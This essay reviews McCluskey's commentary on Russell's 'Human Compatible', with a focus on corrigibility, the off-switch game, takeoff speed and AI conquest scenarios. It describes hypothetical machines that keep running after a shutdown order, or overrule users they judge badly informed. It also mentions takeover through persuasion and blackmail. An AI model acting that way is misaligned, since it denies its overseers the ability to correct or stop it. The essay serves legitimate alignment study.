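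In McCluskey's summary, the AI should keep records of its reasoning for the user and ask about its plans as often as the user is likely to want. It should also assume that its job is local. If a user would prefer that people in another country not die of malaria, the AI shouldn't conclude that the user wants it to do something about malaria.

Both Russell and Harms would give a machine a single goal and have it learn what people want. Russell's machine would accept correction because it is uncertain about people's preferences, while Harms's would do so because its goal is to help people make corrections.

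Suppose each machine is 99 percent sure that its plan is good, and an owner who errs 5 percent of the time orders it to shut down. If wrongly continuing and wrongly stopping would be equally bad, Russell's machine does better by its own standards if it carries on. Harms's machine shuts down, perhaps after telling her why it disagrees. Learning more about what she wants doesn't weaken its reason to obey, so Harms's design would avoid the problem of fully updated deference if someone could reliably give a machine that goal.

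Unlike Russell, Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from systems trained to satisfy people's preferences, and he thinks it is a better target than human values. McCluskey's definition of corrigibility is closer to Russell's. He wrote that a corrigible agent does what the user wants, in a sense close to what "a fully informed version of the user would want". An AI that took this literally could overrule the actual user whenever it thought she was badly informed, although McCluskey also said that it should shut down when ordered to.

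McCluskey therefore endorses Russell's general direction, which is to have the machine learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed list of values, and to keep it open to correction. He doesn't clearly endorse the claim that uncertainty will make the machine open to correction. He didn't discuss that claim, or the objections to it, in the post.

McCluskey raised the odds mostly because he had come to think that such a machine was more feasible and required a smaller departure from what companies were already doing. AIs had learned to understand human concepts while their goals still seemed fairly malleable, and he now thought developers could probably train an AI built with existing methods to be corrigible. A company could change what it trains its models to do without starting over with a different design. He thought companies were instead giving their models values that conflict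 with corrigibility, but he called this "a dumb mistake" that people could talk them out of.

He didn't put a new number on Russell's rules. The closest he came in the post was a guess that if the companies pursued corrigibility with "a rocket-science level of diligence", the chances of success would be no worse than Project Apollo's. That guess doesn't account for the chance that they would be that diligent. He also saw corrigibility as a way to buy time, and had no concrete solution for verifying it or for deciding whose corrections an AI should accept.

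### Corrigibility after Russell

In *IABIED* (2025), an October post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, McCluskey wrote that he was "60% confident that the path to safety involves a focus on corrigibility". This is a weaker claim than the one he had given 5 or 10 percent, since a path can involve a focus on corrigibility without using Russell's rules, and can still fail. He thought the largest remaining obstacle was observing how corrigible an AI is. He compared the problem to creating an army that won't stage a coup. Tests can show that soldiers usually obey civilian authorities, but it is hard to verify what they will do in a situation unlike any of the tests.

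He also hadn't given up on something like Drexler's approach. He wanted companies to build AIs that were superhuman at some kinds of prediction but had short-term goals and little ability to steer events. The companies would then use these AIs to predict which AI strategies would work. He thought this was feasible because much of the progress in AIs' ability to steer events had come from deliberate efforts to produce it.

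In November 2025, Harms published a critique of his own work. The overview in *0. CAST* now says that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically". Harms also became more doubtful about whether a nearly corrigible AI would help its makers finish the job, and about succeeding without better theory, though he didn't think this invalidated everything. McCluskey had never relied on the mathematics, and had said he couldn't tell whether it would clarify things or confuse them. The doubt about nearly corrigible AI matters more to him, because in 2024 he had been growing more confident that a really careful implementation would become more corrigible over time.

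In *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment* (2026), which he labeled speculation, McCluskey went further than Harms. He argued that a corrigible AI would keep learning what its principal wants until it could act without instructions and was probably indistinguishable from an AI that shared the principal's values. The two might still differ if the principal's instructions and values conflicted. McCluskey hoped that an advanced AI could help the principal notice such conflicts, and thought it safer to deal with them once that help was available.

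Harms doubted that oversight would survive that long. He argued that a preschooler can't really vet an adult's plans, even if the adult sincerely wants to be corrected. He saw a "maybe 25%" chance that people would need a corrigible AI to work at speeds and complexities that a team of wise operators couldn't verify. McCluskey answered that the preschooler would do no better at training an AI to have the right values or at writing good rules for one. Complexity worried him less than it worried Harms, because someone who trusts a mechanic's honesty doesn't need to follow the mechanic's reasoning about wheel alignment. But he admitted that decisions too urgent for consultation were "a real problem".

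Jeremy Gillen, another critic, argues that the process of finding and correcting faults will run out before the AI is fully corrigible (the "engineering feedback loop will use up all its fuel"). McCluskey took this as a claim that alignment is hard in general, not that corrigibility is worse than other strategies. He added that AI slightly better than humans would make the danger easier to see and could help people negotiate an international agreement to slow down.

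Both of his replies are reasonable as comparisons of corrigibility with the alternatives, but they don't answer Gillen's claim that the process will stop too early. The AI that McCluskey expects to help with the problem would itself still be incompletely corrigible, and he expected such an AI to behave well in situations close to its training but possibly not in unusual ones.

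## His verdict on the book as an argument and as an introduction

Besides discussing Russell's design, McCluskey questioned how the book describes AI research and handles superintelligence, and he judged how useful it would be to other readers.

### Did AI researchers have a blind spot?

Russell's case for a change of course starts from the claim that AI researchers follow a "standard model" of building machines to optimize fixed objectives. In his review of *Human Compatible*, McCluskey wasn't sure how standard this model was. He saw no expert consensus promoting it, and thought people mostly used it as a simple way to discuss goals in the abstract. Few people seemed to be defending it against Russell, and McCluskey couldn't tell whether Russell thought otherwise.

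Russell answers that last question in *Human Compatible*, where he writes that AI researchers, himself included, "never really examined" the assumption that machines should have objectives and pursue them. He would therefore expect the assumption to have few defenders, since people rarely defend one they haven't noticed.

A reader who replied to McCluskey's review made a similar point, that nearly every algorithm AI researchers produce, old or new, needs someone to specify the goal. Nobody had to adopt the standard model as a policy, because it was how people did AI research. The reader knew of one exception, human-robot interaction, whose researchers had already struggled with objectives that are hard to write down.

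Russell describes two routines that programmers wrote for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. One generates the legal moves, and the other checks whether a position is won or lost. If someone gave AlphaGo the goal of visiting a planet near Proxima Centauri, it would search through billions of sequences of Go moves for one that gets there.

Russell accurately describes how AI is developed in practice, and "standard model" is a fair name for it. The description still fits language models, which developers train to predict text and then to score well on a learned reward. But McCluskey is right that the standard model was never a doctrine, and that most of Russell's opponents disagree with him about which questions to ask.

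Russell and McCluskey also disagreed about uncertainty in a machine's objective. AI researchers had treated uncertainty about the world as a central problem since the 1980s, but still assumed that the machine had no uncertainty about its objective. Russell called this a "huge blind spot". McCluskey thought most researchers had been right to postpone the subject, because making the objective uncertain in the AI systems of 2020 would "add complexity, without producing any clear benefit".

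The off-switch game shows when he is right. A machine that can't learn anything more about what its owner wants should consider only an action's average value, so it will behave exactly like a machine that is certain of that value. Uncertainty about the objective changes a machine's behavior only if it can learn more before it acts, for instance by asking its owner, which an image classifier trained on a fixed set of labels can't do.

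Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, published on Slate Star Codex about two weeks after McCluskey's, describes an example from Russell's book that shows the added complexity. A robot has excellent evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The robot can't learn this if it never considered the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it can conclude only what she wanted at one particular minute while standing in one particular room.

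Still, some systems could already have benefited. The social media algorithms that Russell criticizes dealt with users all day and could have asked them what they wanted. He also gives an example from ordinary software. A routine that must calculate an answer to a fixed precision may run for weeks, when it might do better to stop after twenty seconds, show the user its result so far and ask whether to continue.

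Russell's view that researchers overlooked the question is more convincing. "Postponed" suggests that they had considered it and put it off, while Russell suspects that, with a few exceptions, they just accepted the standard model. But McCluskey is probably right that the oversight had done most of them little harm by 2020.

### Takeoff and machine IQ

McCluskey thought Russell often sounded closer to Bostrom and MIRI than to mainstream AI researchers, so he was surprised that Russell "dismisses recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff". In a fast takeoff, AI goes from human-level to far superhuman in a short time, often by improving itself. McCluskey couldn't tell whether Russell had good intuitions he had failed to explain or was avoiding ideas that weren't mainstream enough.

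This doesn't fit Russell's main discussion of the subject. He describes the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". Russell finds this plausible and compares it to a chemical explosion, in which each reaction releases enough energy to start more than one other.

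Russell adds that the returns might diminish instead. Suppose a machine's first redesign of itself gains 10 points of ability (the numbers are invented). If each later redesign gains half as much as the last, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each gains 1.5 times as much, ten redesigns add more than 1,100. Russell sees no obvious way to prove that an explosion must happen, but points out that if a superhuman machine got stuck trying to improve itself, humans would have gotten stuck even sooner and could not have built superintelligence. He writes that "the game would be over" if an explosion came before people could control slightly superhuman machines.

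The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), quotes a passage in which Russell is "fairly confident" that people have some breathing space, because superintelligence still needs several major breakthroughs, and gives a rough timeline of eighty years. The number of breakthroughs left affects when superintelligence arrives, not how quickly AI improves after the last one. If this was Russell's reason for doubting a fast takeoff, McCluskey was right to find it weak, though he doesn't cite a passage and may have been thinking of a different one.

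The timeline soon looked long. In September 2025, McCluskey wrote in *If Anyone Builds It* that many trend lines suggested AI would surpass humans in the early 2030s.

By October 2025 he also had a clearer position on takeoff. In a post that month on Bayesian Investor, he wrote that an AI would almost certainly be able to conquer humanity if it gained godlike powers within days of reaching human level. He thought conquest looked unlikely if AI took a decade to become clearly but not dramatically smarter than any human at every task. He expected something in between, fast enough that Yudkowsky and Soares's view "won't end up looking foolish, but will look overconfident". He also saw a better than 50 percent chance that some alarming event would significantly change AI policy before it was too late, though he would have said about 5 percent if he had believed in MIRI's version of a sudden takeoff.

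Russell's advice to solve the control problem first makes sense whether AI pulls ahead quickly or slowly. The speed may matter more for his design, because a mistake like Carey's sign error would be much easier to find and fix if AI took ten years to pull ahead rather than ten days.

McCluskey also accused Russell of contradicting himself about machine intelligence. On page 48, Russell writes that people who say "machine IQ" is rising rapidly and threatening to exceed human IQ "are talking nonsense". A hundred pages later, he attacks Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, for calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

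In context, Russell's two claims are compatible, because he objects to rating machines with a single score. IQ works for people because a person who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others, but the machines of 2019 had very uneven abilities. He compares giving them an IQ to entering four-legged animals in a human decathlon, where horses would run fast but have trouble with the pole vault. He repeats the objection on page 148, just before he turns to Kelly.

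Russell makes both points in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an October 2019 article drawn from the book. He writes that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine is meaningless. But he argues that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees. This doesn't help the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans let them.

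Suppose a person scores 5 for memory, 5 for planning and 5 for persuasion, while a machine scores 3, 9 and 9. Turning those scores into one number requires deciding how much each ability counts. Even without a single number, the person has good reason to worry about the machine, since her better memory won't help her much.

"Nonsense" was too strong, though. Russell based that judgment on how narrow AI was, citing AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that could play only certain two-player games. A single language model can now do a far wider range of tasks. Its abilities are still uneven, but people who talk loosely about machines overtaking human intelligence have a better case than in 2019.

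McCluskey and Alexander both regretted that Russell had not made fun of Kelly, and both pointed to a satirical argument that machines bigger than humans are impossible.

### Good AI against bad AI

Bostrom has proposed using beneficial superintelligent AI to detect and destroy dangerous AI. Russell replies that the image of humans "huddling in bunkers" while "titanic forces" fight around them is hardly reassuring, even if some of the machines are on their side.

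McCluskey found this a strange answer, because Bostrom assumes that the good AI, or perhaps a coalition of them, is far more powerful than any new rival, so there would be little need for a battle. McCluskey expected something more like Stuxnet, the computer worm that quietly sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. He acknowledged that people disagree about how large the difference in power would be and that there is no obvious way to predict it, but he complained that Russell says little about it. He also argued that if battles between AIs endanger bystanders, someone would have to guarantee that nobody ever builds a bad AI, and that Russell showed "no sign" of having a plan for this.

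McCluskey is right about the difference in power, which Russell doesn't discuss in his reply to Bostrom. He is less fair about the rest, since Russell does not reject defensive AI and writes that "we should use the tools at our disposal". Russell also has the beginnings of a plan for stopping bad AI early. He wants a coordinated international campaign against cybercrime, including an expansion of the Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty. The campaign could serve as a model for preventing uncontrolled AI, and would help spread the idea that creating such programs is as suicidal as creating pandemic organisms.

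That is far from a guarantee, and Russell's own figures on cybercrime make it look difficult. He says people are already losing the battle against malicious software, and cites an estimate of two billion victims and about $600 billion in annual costs.

The dispute depends partly on takeoff speed. A fast takeoff could leave one AI far ahead, as Bostrom assumes, and if that AI is good, it could stop a newcomer without much of a fight. A slow takeoff is more likely to produce several AIs of similar strength, which makes Russell's battles easier to imagine.

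By October 2025, McCluskey was counting on AI defenses without assuming that one side would be far stronger, and he expected "a close call" over whether the defenses would improve fast enough. He thought the main uncertainty about whether a superintelligence could defeat humans was what kind of AI would be defending them. He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares made too little of the fact that people would have AI smarter than any single human to help build those defenses before a superintelligence arrived. In his September review he had written that an AI attack would be unusually hard to defend against, and that a realistic one would probably involve mundane methods such as persuasion, blackmail and control of drone swarms. In October he still didn't imagine titanic battles.

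McCluskey also disagreed with Russell about why rats and bacteria get little attention in public policy. He thought the reason was mostly human selfishness. Russell's explanation was that humans are "utility monsters" compared with rats and bacteria, meaning that humans gain so much more from resources that maximizing total welfare would favor humans. McCluskey said he hadn't given enough attention to the preferences of rats and bacteria to know whether that comparison was true.

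### The book as an introduction

McCluskey called the first half of the book "ok." It is a partly historical account of AI for readers who don't know much about it. In the philosophical part, he found some good thoughts about how hard it is to infer preferences and some "rather ordinary" ones about utilitarianism.

McCluskey placed more value on what the book might do for the field. Russell had much more relevant prestige than anyone who had previously written about the long-term risks. McCluskey expected the book to be "somewhat effective" at making safety research more diverse and at keeping the AI debate from splitting into two tribes. He wanted more books like it because he thought it was too early to choose the best approach to safety. He thought the researchers who eventually built human-level AI would probably know better which approaches were feasible.

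Russell also worries about tribalism. In the October 2019 article, he blames it for some AI researchers' claim that superhuman AI is impossible, and he asks the field to stop the "tribal name-calling". Yet his book has a section called "Instantly regrettable remarks", which collects bad arguments from well-known AI researchers, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. Although he leaves out the researchers' names, this is an odd way to reduce tribalism.

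McCluskey was more enthusiastic about two later introductions. One was Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which he reviewed in a 2021 Bayesian Investor post of the same name. The book is mostly about problems in existing AI. He had expected to dislike that focus, because most writers who adopt it miss how large a catastrophe could be, but he found the book readable, well researched and too cautious to make many mistakes. Christian explained how to remove gender bias from a neural network's word associations in enough detail that McCluskey could mostly see how to do it himself. McCluskey called the book "an excellent initial introduction to AI risks" for almost anyone.

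In January 2025, on Bayesian Investor, he called McKee's *Uncontrollable* "by far the best introduction" to the subject for beginners. He estimated that its faults, mostly overconfidence, made it perhaps 10 percent less valuable than an ideal book. Reading it also prompted him to reconsider his views, and he lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from 15 to 12 percent.

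McCluskey recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with more reservations. He called its first part essential reading for anyone who isn't at least mildly worried about AI, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident in dismissing some safety strategies. He advised readers to remember Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says something is impossible.

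Alexander had half-jokingly used the same rule to recommend Russell, who was 58, distinguished though not yet elderly, and saying that superintelligence is possible. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now took AI safety seriously, and he admired how Russell made the risk "not sound weird". But he thought the chapter on misuse made current problems such as deepfakes sound more alarming than the evidence justified.

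Alex Turner, whose review McCluskey recommended, had spent two summers at Russell's research center. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019), he called the book "a key tool for outreach", though he wished Russell had been less sassy with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. He worried that Russell's approach would work only if designers got a series of components nearly right, including how the machine identifies the human it should learn from.

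Hanson was the least persuaded. Russell quotes Alexander as saying that believers and skeptics about AI risk both want a few bright people to work on the early parts of the problem. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson pointed out that Russell wants much more, since he asks AI and related fields to give up their standard approach. Hanson didn't think Russell had made "a remotely sufficient case" for such a large change. He and McCluskey both mentioned Drexler's narrow services as an alternative, but McCluskey wanted people to develop more approaches right away, while Hanson preferred to save resources until people knew more about what the systems would look like. Hanson compared the book to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. Waiting was easier to defend on Russell's timeline of eighty years than on the timeline McCluskey had reached by 2025.
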